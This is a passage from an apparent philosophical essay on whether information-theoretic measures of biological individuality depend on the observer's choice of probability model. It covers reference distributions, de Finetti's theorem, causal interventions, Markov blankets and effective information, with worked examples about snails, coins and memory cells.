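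Jaynes's remedy was to include what we know about a system's history. He cites spin echoes, in which a sample with no observable magnetization spontaneously becomes strongly magnetized because of how an experimenter treated it earlier. The usual macroscopic variables don't capture this dependence on history, much as A* didn't capture the coin's three-minute pattern.

### When the dynamics make observers agree

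An older piece of mathematics, the method of arbitrary functions, suggests why different people's predictions about ice agree and turn out to be right. Neither pure belief nor pure chance explains this.

Suppose a wheel has one red half and one black half, and the pointer starts at the boundary, so that it passes over red in the first half of each turn and black in the second. One person thinks long spins are likelier, with a probability density that rises in proportion to the distance turned. Another thinks short spins are likelier, with a density that falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum distance. If the wheel can make at most one turn, they give red probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent. If it can make up to 100 turns, they give it 49.75 and 50.25 per cent. They still disagree about how far the wheel will turn, but their probabilities for red are almost equal because even a small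 part of that range contains about as much red as black.

Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, uses the term "epistemic chances" for probabilities that combine reasonable beliefs about initial conditions with physical facts about the dynamics. He thinks they are neither purely epistemic nor purely physical. He claims that the standard distribution over microstates gives effectively the same probabilities for the outcomes of experiments as any other distribution we should take seriously, so we don't have to prove that it is the uniquely correct one.

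This view closes much of the gap in Jaynes's reply, since the agreement between observers now has a physical cause and experiments can test the probabilities. But it still depends on which beliefs count as "reasonable". Someone who is certain that the wheel will make exactly 37.2 turns gives red a probability of one, and no number of turns will change that. Such a belief seems unreasonable because nobody could know the spin so precisely, but that judgement is about what people can know and doesn't follow from the dynamics.

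Using the dynamics to settle the reference distribution also works better for some systems than for others. Suppose one person gives the snail a 0.9 probability of being active now and another gives it 0.1, but they agree about how it changes state. The gap between them shrinks by a factor of 0.78 every hour, so after 20 hours they agree to within about half a percentage point. If they start with the same disagreement about a memory cell that has a one-in-a-million chance of changing state each minute, they are still 28 percentage points apart after a year. The dynamics produce agreement by erasing the effects of the starting state, so they settle the reference distribution least well for systems that keep their state best, which are the systems a theory of individuality most needs to cover.

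### Belief about unknown frequencies

Researchers often speak of a snail's unknown probability of staying as it is, and revise their estimates as data come in. This language seems to require a real chance or frequency for them to be ignorant of. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that it doesn't. Suppose a biologist watches many snails for an hour each and writes 1 for every snail that stays in the same state and 0 for every snail that changes. Suppose also that she regards the snails as exchangeable, and would still do so however long the series became. De Finetti's theorem says that the probability she gives to any particular sequence of n results with k ones must then have the form

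P = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ),

where F is a distribution over numbers θ between 0 and 1. She therefore reasons exactly as if each snail had the same fixed but unknown probability θ of staying as it is, and F expressed her uncertainty about it. She is also committed to believing, with probability one, that the frequency of ones in an endless series would settle down, and θ is the value it would settle on.

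The theorem also explains how people with different beliefs can come to agree. Suppose one biologist expects a frequency of 0.5 and gives that the weight of two observations, while another expects 0.1 and gives that the weight of ten. After 890 of 1,000 snails have stayed as they were, the biologists assign probabilities of 0.889 and 0.882 to the next one doing the same. This agreement requires both to regard the snails as exchangeable and neither to have ruled out the true frequency in advance. The data can't establish exchangeability, because a biologist who thinks one snail's outcome is no evidence about another's can accept every observation and still learn nothing about the next snail.

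For A*, the relevant data are usually successive states of one organism. These are not exchangeable, because a snail's active hours come in runs. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version of the theorem for this case in 1980. It applies if the observer gives equal probability to any two records that begin in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of step. For example, 00110 and 01100 must have equal probability, because both start at 0 and contain one step of each of the four kinds. If the system also keeps returning to its starting state, the observer reasons as if it were a Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities.

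On the epistemic reading, "A* is 0.5 bits" can therefore mean either that 0.5 bits is the value calculated from a person's present beliefs about consecutive states, or that it is their estimate of the value the long-run frequencies would give. The two values can differ, as they do for the coin of unknown bias.

### What "A* is 0.5 bits" asserts

| Reading | What it asserts about one snail | What would make it false | Main difficulty |
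|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in one run | Counts of consecutive states in the snail's own record give 0.5 bits | A correct count that gives another value | The value changes as the record grows, and is zero for a snail that never changes state |
| Frequencies in an ensemble | Counts over a long series of repetitions would give 0.5 bits | Different frequencies in that series | Somebody has to choose what counts as a repetition, and one snail can't reveal the whole series |
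| Physical chance | The snail has tendencies that give 0.5 bits, even if it lives for only an hour | Different tendencies, for which frequencies are evidence but never proof | Determinism seems to leave only chances of zero and one, and the best-system reply may not give a single value |
| Rational belief | Anyone with certain stated information should hold probabilities that give 0.5 bits | An error in the reasoning or the information, but nothing the snail does by itself | Different distributions can claim to express the same ignorance, and rational beliefs need not match frequencies |
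| Epistemic chance | The dynamics turn all reasonable beliefs about the snail's initial microstate into probabilities that give about 0.5 bits | A reasonable belief that leads to a clearly different value | "Reasonable" is vague, and beliefs about a system that hardly ever changes may not converge |

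## Does the choice of model make individuality partly subjective?

Two biologists can watch the same snail, make no mistakes and still report different values of A*. One might take the probabilities from the snail's own record and the other from a population of snails. The worry that this makes individuality partly subjective rests on an argument:

1. A*, A and nC are functions of a probability distribution.
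2. One recorded history does not determine that distribution.
3. Observers with the same record can therefore use different distributions without ignoring any evidence.
4. Different distributions can give different values of the measures.
5. So how far something is an individual depends partly on who is measuring it.

Premise 1 is true by definition. The frozen bit is enough to support premises 2 and 4, because its record fits both an ensemble with an A* of one bit and an ensemble with an A* of zero.

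The step to 5 is the weak point, because a shortage of evidence can make a quantity unknown without making it subjective. Before anyone had measured the distance to a star, astronomers with the same evidence could disagree about it, but the distance didn't depend on the astronomer. The argument needs another premise, that nothing beyond the record makes one of the distributions the right one. Someone who thinks the probabilities are physical chances will reject this premise, while someone who thinks they express rational belief may accept it. The replies below are attempts either to find something that makes one distribution right or to do without it.

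### Objective units and chosen lenses

The conclusion that individuality is partly subjective would be awkward for the theory's founders. Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?* describes Krakauer, in the reporter's wording, as wanting a more natural, objective way to identify biological units, based on a system's own dynamics. His collaborator Jessica Flack told the magazine that they wanted a definition that assumes little about the answer in advance. In the earlier version of the theory, Krakauer and colleagues hoped an algorithm could "extract natural levels" from measurements by separating legitimate groupings from spurious ones.

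Krakauer and colleagues are more guarded in the 2020 version. They still ask whether ant colonies and viruses are individuals only because of human perceptual bias or are real in a deeper physical sense. But they compare their measures to filters and lenses, such as an infrared camera that picks up patterns invisible in ordinary light. They also say they are offering different informational "windows" on individuality, not trying to find the best partition into system and environment.

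Using a lens is compatible with objectivity. A photographer chooses the infrared filter, but the warm patch it reveals is there whichever filter she chooses. The comparison suits coarse-graining well, because grouping fine states into broader ones only removes information. Coarse-graining can therefore lower A* or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

The comparison fails for the reference distribution. No filter can find a bit of information in a record of all zeros, because any way of sorting identical entries gives identical results. To get one bit from the frozen cell, the observer has to add copies of the cell that hold 1, which were never in the record. Krakauer and colleagues also compare their approach to "model free" searches in particle physics, which look for anomalies without assuming how new particles behave. Those searches can work without a model of the new particle partly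 because physicists can repeat proton collisions billions of times under nearly the same conditions, and no comparable repetition is possible with an ant colony.

### Levels of description

One can accept the dependence on the observer by holding that individuality was always meant to be relative to a description. Bourrat (2024) reads the theory this way in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*. On his reading, several levels of description can qualify as levels of individuality at once, none of them is privileged, and the theory carries no metaphysical commitments. Saying that a new level of individuality has emerged means that descriptions at that level allow accurate predictions. A researcher who describes ants and another who describes the colony then don't contradict each other, because they are describing the same system at different levels.

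This deals with disagreements about which variables to use and how to group them. It doesn't help when two researchers choose the same variables, grouping and time step but still get different values, as they can when both describe the frozen cell as one bit read once a minute.

In *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, Bourrat explains the theory as saying that the more accurately one can predict a system's later state from its earlier state, the more of an individual it is. This emphasis on prediction also hides where the two researchers disagree. Both predict the frozen cell perfectly, and they differ only over H(S′), the uncertainty they would have had about the later state without seeing the present one. A forecaster in a desert who says "no rain" every day is right almost every time but gives almost no information, because everybody already expected no rain. A* likewise measures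 improvement over a baseline, which comes from the reference distribution.

If the theory dropped the baseline and used accuracy alone, the researchers would agree about the frozen cell, but any quantity that never changes would get a perfect score. That includes the number of moons the Earth has, which a theory of individuality should be able to exclude.

### Observers who learn from the same data

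Disagreements between observers may be only temporary. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this, known as the merging of opinions. Suppose two observers see the same growing record, and every event to which the first gives a positive probability also has a positive probability for the second. Then the first observer must assign probability one to their predictions becoming arbitrarily close. The theorem covers predictions about the whole future, not only the next step. If the condition holds in both directions, each observer expects to end up agreeing with the other.

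Suppose two biologists consider two hypotheses about a snail. Under the first, it stays as it is with probability 0.89 each hour, which gives an A* of 0.5 bits. Under the second, its successive states are independent and equally likely, which gives an A* of zero. One biologist thinks the hypotheses equally likely, while the other gives the 0.89 hypothesis a chance of one in a million. If the 0.89 hypothesis is true, each hour provides on average half a bit of evidence for it. The doubtful biologist needs about 20 bits to overcome her initial doubt, so after about 40 hours she thinks the hypotheses roughly equally likely, and 20 hours later she favours the right one by about a thousand to one. If she had given it a probability of zero, no amount of evidence would have changed her mind.

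The condition that the observers agree about what is possible is a strong one. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another thinks that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Because the second person spreads her probability over infinitely many biases, she gives a bias of exactly one half a probability of zero, even though she hasn't ruled out a fair coin in any ordinary sense. If the coin is fair, her predictions for the next toss will approach the first person's prediction of one half. But they will always disagree about whether the long-run frequency is exactly one half, which he gives a probability of one and she gives zero. This disagreement hardly matters for A*, because A* concerns only consecutive states, and both people will come to regard those as independent. A theory of individuality therefore doesn't need merging in the full sense of the theorem.

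A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns what will happen next in the run that both observers are watching. Suppose one engineer thinks that half of all frozen cells hold 0, and another thinks that nine in ten do. Before looking at a particular cell, they calculate an A* of 1 bit and 0.47 bits respectively. They look once and see 0. Both now predict that this cell will always read 0, so their opinions about it have merged, and if they recalculate A* for this run from their new beliefs, they both get zero. But they still disagree about the collection of cells almost as much as before, because they can learn little about it from one cell, and further readings of the same cell will never settle the disagreement.

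So the reply works when the observers disagree about a system's regular behavior and the system continues to show it, but not when they disagree about what else the system might have been.

### A process's own minimal model

A different reply is that the process itself determines one model, whatever the observers believe. This reply is based on computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore use the theory to argue that the macrostates of physics are both subjective and objective.

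Two histories belong to the same group, called a causal state, if and only if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Knowing a process's causal state is as good for prediction as knowing its entire past. Any other grouping that predicts equally well must divide the histories at least as finely, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero. The causal states are therefore the unique simplest set of states that loses no predictive information. The entropy of the distribution over them is the statistical complexity, which is the amount of information about the past needed for the best possible prediction.

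The coin that shows each face for three minutes at a time has six causal states, because its last three faces determine exactly where it is in its six-minute cycle. Its statistical complexity is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If a researcher uses these six states as S, A* is also 2.58 bits, compared with 0.082 bits when S is only the present face. For the snail that stays as it is with probability 0.89, the causal states are just "active" and "withdrawn", and the statistical complexity is 1 bit. A* is still 0.5 bits, because only half of that 1 bit is information about the snail's future. A series of independent tosses has a single causal state and a statistical complexity of zero.

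Shalizi and Moore think scientists reach such states by refining their variables. They start with variables they can observe and care about, and this choice is the subjective part. If the history of those variables helps predict their future even when their present values are known, the scientists look for further variables and build instruments to measure them. They stop when the refined states form a Markov process. The dynamics determine where refinement stops from a given start, but different starting variables can lead to different stopping points. Shalizi and Moore regard this as a strength. Thermodynamics describes a fluid by bulk quantities and hydrodynamics by local densities, and both theories are well tested. If macrostates were purely objective, they argue, physicists would have to choose between the two.

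This is the best available answer to one kind of arbitrariness. A researcher no longer has to decide how many past readings to include in the present state, and she can justify her choice in a way other researchers have to accept. Shalizi and Moore add that algorithms can recover the causal states from enough data under mild statistical assumptions.

However, the definition of a causal state uses the probabilities of futures given pasts, so it presupposes a distribution over histories. The complexity of the frozen bit therefore still depends on whether that distribution describes the ensemble or a single run. Over the ensemble there are two possible histories, all zeros and all ones, which lead to different futures. They form two causal states, and the complexity is one bit if both are equally likely. In a single run only one history occurs, so there is one causal state and the complexity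 is zero.

Similarly, when a process is not stationary, its dynamics can determine which distinctions matter without determining how much information they carry. Shalizi and Moore extend the theory to processes in which a given history always leads to the same probabilities for the future, whatever the date. The causal states of such a process are fixed, but the probability of being in each one can vary over time, and so can the statistical complexity.

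### Letting the system set the standard

Maxwell Ramstead, who works on a rival theory, told Quanta Magazine that the measures leave out something important, which is that organisms have access to information about their own individuation. He doubted that an organism could use the quantities Krakauer and Flack define to stay in existence. If he is right, the organism might provide the missing standard for choosing a probability model. The relevant probabilities would be the ones it uses, or the ones that matter to its survival, and the choice would not depend on the scientist's preferences.

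Crutchfield and Jurgens supply some of the tools for the first option. They study an agent that reads a stream of observations and interprets each one with an internal model. They call the information the agent obtains "inherent" if it uses the minimal predictive model just described and has seen enough to know which causal state the environment is in, and "subjective" if it uses any other model.

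Suppose the agent's model gives a probability of 0.89 that each observation will match the last, but the observations are in fact independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The information in an observation is −log₂ of its probability, so under the agent's model a match carries 0.17 bits and a mismatch 3.18 bits. Half the observations are matches, so the average is 1.68 bits. Under the correct model, every observation carries one bit, so using the wrong model adds an average of 0.68 bits per observation.

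Letting such a model define individuality would be a mistake. Suppose a snail modelled its own activity and wrongly expected to stay in its current state with probability 0.89. Its A* under that model would be 0.5 bits, although its actual states showed no memory, so its error would make it count as more of an individual. Requiring the model to be correct would avoid this, but a correct model is one that matches the true distribution of the process, which the reply was supposed to supply. Many candidates for individuality, such as vortices and ecosystems, also presumably have no model of themselves.

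Crutchfield and Jurgens don't offer their work as a theory of individuality, and their assumptions would be too narrow for one. They assume that the environment is stationary and that the agent has a fixed model and only observes, whereas most organisms learn and all of them change their surroundings. Crutchfield and Jurgens plan to relax these assumptions in later papers.

Survival looks more promising because organisms can fail at it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. They identify it by scrambling the correlations between system and environment and comparing the system's later "viability" with what it would have been otherwise. Moving rocks to different fields barely changes how many last the year,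 but moving birds that have hidden food to different forests kills many of them, because they no longer know where their food is.

In one of their simulations, food is equally likely to be at any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and can eat from one place away. It has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about the food's location, but only 1.37 of these are semantic. It can reach the three middle places without moving, so it gains nothing from distinguishing between them. Losing all the information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits. For a second agent, which runs away from where it thinks the food is, the same information has a value of −13.7 bits.

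The approach separates information that matters to the system from information that merely exists. But it takes as given the division into system and environment, the timescale and the initial distribution, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe as generally "subjective" choices of the scientist. Their measure of viability is the negative of an entropy, so it needs a distribution over the system's states, and they speak of a distribution over rocks or birds. A single bird in a known state has an entropy of zero whether it is alive or dead.

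They suggest that one could choose all three more objectively by searching for the values that maximize semantic information or its value to the system. The resulting distribution would describe the conditions in which the system benefits most from its information. They leave this for future work. One problem is that the search may settle on conditions the system never meets. In the simulation, scrambling leaves about a quarter of the agents unable to find the food. If the food were only ever at the two ends, scrambling would leave half of them unable to find it, so the information would be worth about twice as much. The search would therefore select the harsher world, even if the agent lived in the milder one. Applied to A*, the same rule would choose a second coin that always shows heads for the XOR machine, because A* then reaches its maximum of one bit. Such a rule is objective in the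 sense that everyone who follows it gets the same answer, but that answer may not describe the conditions in which the system actually lives.

Krakauer and colleagues expect that few of the choices, such as variables and timescales, can be known in advance, and that the search for individuals will support some of them. This is reasonable for variables, since a good choice reveals a regularity that was already in the data, but not for the reference distribution, where a higher score may show only that the researcher assumed more uncertainty at the start.

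### Reporting a range

If no single distribution is right, a researcher can calculate the measures for every distribution that the evidence and the question allow, and report the lowest and highest values. Suppose the second coin of the XOR machine showed tails in 100 of the 1,000 minutes she watched it. If its tosses are independent with fixed odds, the probability of tails is very likely between 0.08 and 0.12, which puts A* between 0.47 and 0.60 bits. If she has only a rough idea that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.2, A* is between 0.28 and 0.53 bits.

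Some conclusions hold across a range of probabilities. For this machine, with even odds for the first coin, A* is larger than nC whenever the probability of tails is below 0.11. A researcher who knows only that the probability of tails is between 0.02 and 0.1 can therefore conclude that A* exceeds nC, even though she can't give an exact value for either. If her range is 0.1 to 0.2, she should report that she can't tell whether A* exceeds nC.

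The endpoints of a probability range don't always give the full range of A*. If the probability of tails is between 0.4 and 0.7, A* is 0.03 bits at 0.4 and 0.12 bits at 0.7, but it falls to zero at 0.5. In this machine, the lowest A* and the lowest nC also never occur together, because the two always add up to one bit.

A range may also mix uncertainty that more data would reduce with uncertainty that would remain. More readings of the second coin narrow the range for the XOR machine. But no number of readings from a cell frozen at 0 will narrow the range for the share of cells that hold 1, and if every share is admissible, A* can be anything from zero to one bit. It would be better to report one range for what the data leave uncertain and another for the choice of ensemble. The observer still has to judge which distributions are admissible, but the method lets readers who would have judged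 differently see how that judgement affects the result.

### Are Markov blankets in the model or in the world?

Ramstead's preferred alternative has run into the same question. With the neuroscientist Karl Friston, he works on the free-energy principle, according to which any self-organizing system will look as if it predicts its surroundings and tries to reduce its errors. In this theory a Markov blanket separates an organism from its environment. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside: for anyone who knows the state of the blanket, the outside provides no further information about the inside. In the notation of conditional mutual information,

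I(inside;outside|blanket) = 0.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for a property of statistical models that a modeller can use to identify which variables she can ignore. In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that writers on the free-energy principle had slid from this use into treating the blanket as a physical boundary, like a cell membrane. They proposed calling the two kinds "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets". Scientists need only Pearl blankets to make inferences about a system. The claim that the system itself makes inferences behind a real boundary requires Friston blankets, and Bruineberg and colleagues hold that it also requires philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics can't provide.

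Ramstead questioned both distinctions in a reply, partly on the basis of instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools and need not mirror the world. Michael Kirchhoff, Julian Kiverstein and Ian Robertson defend a realist view of the free-energy principle. They think that a model can have properties that don't literally match the world without being only a tool, and that it is a fallacy to conclude otherwise. That seems right, since physicists treat planets as points without doubting that planets exist. But it shows only that blankets could be real, not which of the many blankets in a model correspond to anything.

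A small example supports the distinction that Bruineberg and colleagues draw. Suppose the outside of a cell is cold or hot with equal probability. The membrane is equally likely to be at 1 or 2 degrees when the outside is cold, and at 3 or 4 degrees when it is hot. The cell is active if the membrane is at 3 or 4 degrees. Someone who knows the membrane's temperature knows whether the cell is active, so the outside adds no information about the cell and the membrane is a blanket. Now suppose the membrane is measured with a thermometer that can only distinguish 4 degrees from anything lower. When it gives the lower reading, the cell may be active or not, and the outside temperature determines which. On average, the outside now adds 0.69 bits about the cell, so the membrane as recorded is no longer a blanket. But if the outside were always hot, the membrane as recorded by the same thermometer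 would be a blanket, because a constant outside can't provide any information.

Whether something is a Markov blanket depends on the variables and the probabilities, as A* does, but a cell's membrane holds the cell together however anyone measures it. Those who argue that Markov blankets are real can therefore cite membranes and skins as independent evidence that they have found the right boundary. Krakauer and colleagues deliberately gave up that evidence because they wanted to find individuals that have no membrane, so they have less evidence for deciding between two models that disagree.

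### Dependence without arbitrariness

Life expectancy depends on the choice of reference class, but it isn't arbitrary. An actuary can give a 60-year-old smoker two life expectancies, one from figures for all 60-year-olds and a lower one from figures for smokers of that age. Neither is a mistake, because they describe different groups, and how long the smoker actually lives won't show which group was the right one to use. But a figure based on 20-year-olds would be wrong for both groups, and so would one based on a miscount.

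Many of the choices an observer makes in calculating A* can be defended with reasons that someone with different preferences can assess. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a study of human beings should use a timescale over which information can affect survival, somewhere between 100 milliseconds, about the fastest human reaction time, and 100 years. Researchers can also argue about which measure to use. Bourrat rejects nC as a measure of individuality because it describes a relation between the environment and the system, whereas individuality, on the theory's own account, concerns the system over time. He also points out that a low nC doesn't establish individuality, because the current state of a system that the environment hardly affects may still be a very poor predictor of its future.

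There can also be reasons for choosing a particular reference distribution, if the question is specific enough. For the message left in the XOR machine's first coin, the right odds for the second coin are its actual odds, and an observer who assumes different ones is mistaken. An engineer who asks whether a frozen cell was a good place to store a message has a reason to consider both cells that hold 0 and cells that hold 1, because the writer could have written either. Like Shannon's telephone company, she chooses her ensemble based on what the device is for.

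Although nobody wrote a message into an ant colony, a biologist can still ask how much a colony's present state tells her about its future compared with other colonies in the same forest, and that question specifies an ensemble. The argument for subjectivity fails for questions like hers, because two people who ask the same question and use different distributions can't both be right. But it succeeds when the question is simply how much of an individual the colony is, because that question doesn't specify what to compare the colony with, and none of the replies supplies a comparison.

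How much this matters depends on what biologists want from the concept. Rangeomorphs were fernlike animals, some more than six feet tall, that lived on the sea floor over half a billion years ago. Researchers long took them for colonies, like the sea pens they resemble, until others proposed about 15 years ago that a single animal could have grown into the same shape. Quanta Magazine reports that the palaeontologist Jennifer Hoyal Cuthill studies their branching form as a record of growth, like tree rings. The dispute is about how these animals grew, and that question has an answer even if researchers can never learn it from the fossils. Calculating A* for a rangeomorph would also require a population of possible rangeomorphs, and palaeontologists who agreed completely about how the animal grew could still disagree about which population to use.

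## Do interventions remove the dependence on a distribution?

Two memory cells have read 0 every minute for a year. One works and happens to store a 0, while the other has a fault that resets it to 0 after any write. Their records are identical, so any measure calculated from the records alone is the same for both. An engineer can tell the cells apart by writing a 1 to each and reading them again a minute later. She doesn't need a population of other cells or an assumption about how likely these two were to hold a 0 or a 1.

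Her experiment suggests a way to avoid choosing an ensemble. Researchers could change a system's state and observe what happens, rather than ask what other histories the system might have had.

### Setting a state and observing it

In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, do(S = s) means setting the system to state s from outside, which overrides whatever normally determines S and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Suppose one coin copies a second coin each minute, and the second coin never changes, so the two come to match. An observer who sees heads on the first coin can infer that the second coin also shows heads, and that the first will still show heads in a minute. If she turns the first coin over to tails, she can't infer anything about the second coin from the face she chose, and a minute later the first coin is back at heads.

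In terms of the system's mechanism φ, the two probabilities are

P(s′|s) = Σₑ P(e|s) φ(e,s;s′)

P(s′|do s) = Σₑ P(e) φ(e,s;s′).

The two formulas differ only in the weights on the environment's states, because observing the system's state can change the probabilities of those states, while setting it can't. The second formula also covers states that the system never enters by itself, if φ is known for them. The engineer's experiment supplied φ for the two cells.

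### A causal measure of individuality

Bourrat argues that an individual must be a cause of its own later states. If the environment keeps rebuilding a system that has no influence on the result, he counts the system as a reconstructed entity rather than an individual. A* can't distinguish the two, because the environment may be a common cause of the system's present and next states. The device that copies a slowly changing environment had an A* of 0.87 bits, although its present state has no effect on its next one.

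His replacement is I(S′; do S), the mutual information between the next state and a present state that someone sets at random. For the copying device, this information is zero in every environment. If someone sets the engineer's two cells to 0 or 1 with equal probability, it is one bit for the working cell and zero for the faulty one.

Nobody can set an ant colony to a chosen state while leaving its surroundings alone. Bourrat points out that ideal interventions never occur in the real world, although randomized trials come close. With a correct causal diagram, one can sometimes use observations to calculate what an intervention would do, by conditioning on the variables that influence both cause and effect. In the model of Krakauer and colleagues, the variable to condition on is E, and Bourrat concludes that I(S′; do S) corresponds to A in that model.

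The XOR machine is a counterexample. When both coins are fair, A is one bit, but if the first coin is set at random, knowing its setting doesn't help predict its next face, so I(S′; do S) is zero. The correct adjustment averages the transition probabilities over the environment's states and then calculates the information, whereas A calculates the information for each state of the environment and then averages. The difference is reversed for a coin that always keeps its current face beside a coin that always matches it, where A is zero and I(S′; do S) is one bit.

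Bourrat does say that the two quantities can differ in richer models. For example, a beaver builds a dam, and the pond behind it protects the beaver. Conditioning on the dam would remove this effect of the beaver on its own future. In such cases, Bourrat conditions only on the part of the environment that influences the system, not on the part that the system influences.

Setting states at random has a drawback for a theory of individuality, because it can break a system's match with its environment. Suppose someone tosses a coin whenever it doesn't match a second coin and otherwise leaves it alone. The first coin is then like a plant that might thrive only in the soil it has adapted to. If the coins have always matched and each face is equally likely, A* is one bit. Setting the first coin at random breaks the match half the time, and I(S′; do S) is only 0.19 bits. Krakauer and colleagues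 wanted A* to include what an animal has gained from learning and evolution. Bourrat's measure excludes much of that gain along with passive copying.

I(S′; do S) also requires a probability for each state that the intervention can set. If the engineer writes a 1 only one time in ten, its value for the working cell falls from 1 bit to 0.47. Bourrat says the distribution could be uniform, match the population under study or cover a "normal" range, depending on what the researcher wants to explain. Griffiths and colleagues left biologists with the same choice for the variants of a gene.

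### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already built a causal counterpart of mutual information. They set the states by intervention but weight them by how often they occur without it. They compare adding noise to one part of a system and looking for it in another to tracing water in a river with dye. Amounts of information don't add up as amounts of water do, so adding noise would not measure the flow in the undisturbed system.

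For the flow from S to S′ while someone also sets E, the formula is

Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s|do e) Σₛ′ P(s′|do s, do e) log₂ [P(s′|do s, do e) / Q(s′|do e)],

where Q(s′|do e) is the average of P(s′|do s, do e) over the values of s, with the weights P(s|do e). The flow is large when different settings of S lead to clearly different next states.

In the table below, the two coins have always matched and each face has probability one half. A* is one bit in every row, and A and nC are zero.

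| Rule for the first coin | A* | I(S′; do S) | Flow from S to S′ with E also set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the second coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays if the coins match, lands at random if they don't | 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Ay and Polani use the rules in the first and last rows in an example, where the flows are 1 and 0.31 bits. The rules differ only in what happens when the coins don't match, which never occurs naturally. To tell the rules apart, someone has to create a mismatch or already know the mechanism.

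In another of their examples, two parts start in opposite states and each copies the other at every step. Both then alternate between 0 and 1, just as they would if each ignored the other and flipped its own state. Transfer entropy, which here equals nC, is zero in both cases. The flow from one part to the other is one bit when the parts copy each other and zero when they don't interact.

Information flow is therefore better than A* and nC for finding out what affects what. However, it still takes its weights from the undisturbed distribution. Ay and Polani show that it equals ordinary mutual information for a single chain with no environment. For the working memory cell, it is still one bit over an ensemble of cells and zero in a run where the cell only ever holds 0.

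*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) raises a different objection, that information flow and several rival measures violate natural requirements for causal strength in systems of three or fewer variables. It proposes corrupting one causal link at a time and measuring how much the joint distribution changes. This method also starts from the system's existing distribution.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, make part of the choice explicit by having the researcher state an "intervention protocol", which gives the probability of each setting. Causal information gain is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone intervenes, minus the average uncertainty after each setting. Unlike mutual information, it can be negative. Suppose the coin in the last row of the table sits beside a coin that always shows heads. Undisturbed,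 it shows heads every time, so its future is certain. If someone sets it with even odds, half the settings lead to a toss, so the average uncertainty is half a bit and the gain is −0.5 bits. For a working cell that has always held 0, the gain is zero under any protocol, because there was no uncertainty to reduce. The baseline still depends on the old reference distribution.

### Uniform interventions

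Effective information takes nothing from the undisturbed distribution of the states it sets. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, sets a system to each of its n states with probability 1/n and defines

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D( P(S′|do sᵢ) ‖ P̄(S′) ).

P̄ is the average of the n distributions over next states, and D is the relative entropy, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The result is the mutual information between present and next states when the present state is uniformly distributed.

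Hoel attributes low EI to noise and to degeneracy, in which several states lead to the same next state. The faulty memory cell has no noise but complete degeneracy, so its EI is zero. A working cell has an EI of one bit whether it has held 0 for a year or changed every day, so EI does not show the sudden drop to zero that occurred in a single run of a perfectly frozen cell.

EI also doesn't depend on the starting pattern in the example of ten cells in a ring that copy their left-hand neighbours, whereas a single cell's A* was 0, 0.28 or 1 bit, depending on the pattern. If someone sets every cell at random, a cell's present state provides no information about its next one, while the whole ring's present state provides ten bits about its next state. This seems right, because the pattern persists in the ring and not in any one cell.

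Hoel defends the uniform distribution by comparing it to a randomized trial. The uniform distribution removes the influence of the causes' own probabilities and leaves only the conditional probabilities of their effects. The Intrinsic Perspective's *A primer on causal emergence* compares it to an A/B test with half the cases in each group.

The comparison justifies randomizing but not equal weights. A trial that gives a drug to one patient in ten estimates the same recovery rates as one that gives it to half, although its estimate for the smaller group is less precise. Mutual information, however, depends on the split. For a cell that changes state with probability 0.1, it is 0.53 bits if someone writes 0 and 1 equally often and 0.21 bits if she writes 1 a tenth of the time, even though both experiments reveal the same conditional probabilities.

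### Measuring flexibility

To avoid the dependence on starting conditions and duration that they objected to, Yang and colleagues extend effective information to a system with an environment. They set S and E independently and uniformly, then subtract what each provides alone from what they provide together:

flexibility = I(S,E;S′) − I(S;S′) − I(E;S′).

Under these settings, flexibility equals A − A*. It is one bit for the XOR machine, and zero for a coin that stays as it is and for one that copies its neighbour. Yang and colleagues prove that, given a particular set of axioms, flexibility is the synergistic part of the partial information decomposition. Setting the inputs independently removes the shared part, which researchers have found hardest to define.

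In their test on the 256 elementary cellular automata, mutual information varied with the starting pattern, but each rule had the same flexibility whatever the pattern. It had to, because the calculation uses the rule's list of eight outputs, not a run of the automaton. Rule 110, for example, has a flexibility of 0.70 bits when the two neighbours are the environment. The contrast therefore shows that the measure works as intended, but it isn't separate evidence that the measure is the right one.

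Their work on gene networks is a better test of whether flexibility is useful. Across 63 published models with 5 to 67 nodes, feedback loops had the highest average flexibility of any arrangement of three genes. They also studied cases where a change in the environment moved a network from one steady state to another. The mutual information between consecutive moments correlated with flexibility at 0.49, so the two are related but far from interchangeable.

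Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes a discrete Markov process with known mechanisms. As a first step towards handling unknown mechanisms, they trained a neural network on simulated transitions and used it to calculate flexibility. The results were close to the true values, but the training data covered all the inputs uniformly. A record of an organism's own transitions would omit many input combinations, and a network trained on it would have to extrapolate to them.

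Flexibility isn't a measure of individuality, and Yang and colleagues don't present it as one. A perfect memory has none.

### The environment keeps its odds

The formula for P(s′|do s) contains P(e), so the environment's distribution affects I(S′; do S) even when everyone agrees how to set S. In the XOR machine, setting the first coin to a fair bit gives 0 bits when the second coin shows 1 half the time, 0.531 bits when it shows 1 a tenth of the time, and 1 bit when it never shows 1. A* had the same values without any intervention because the two coins were already independent.

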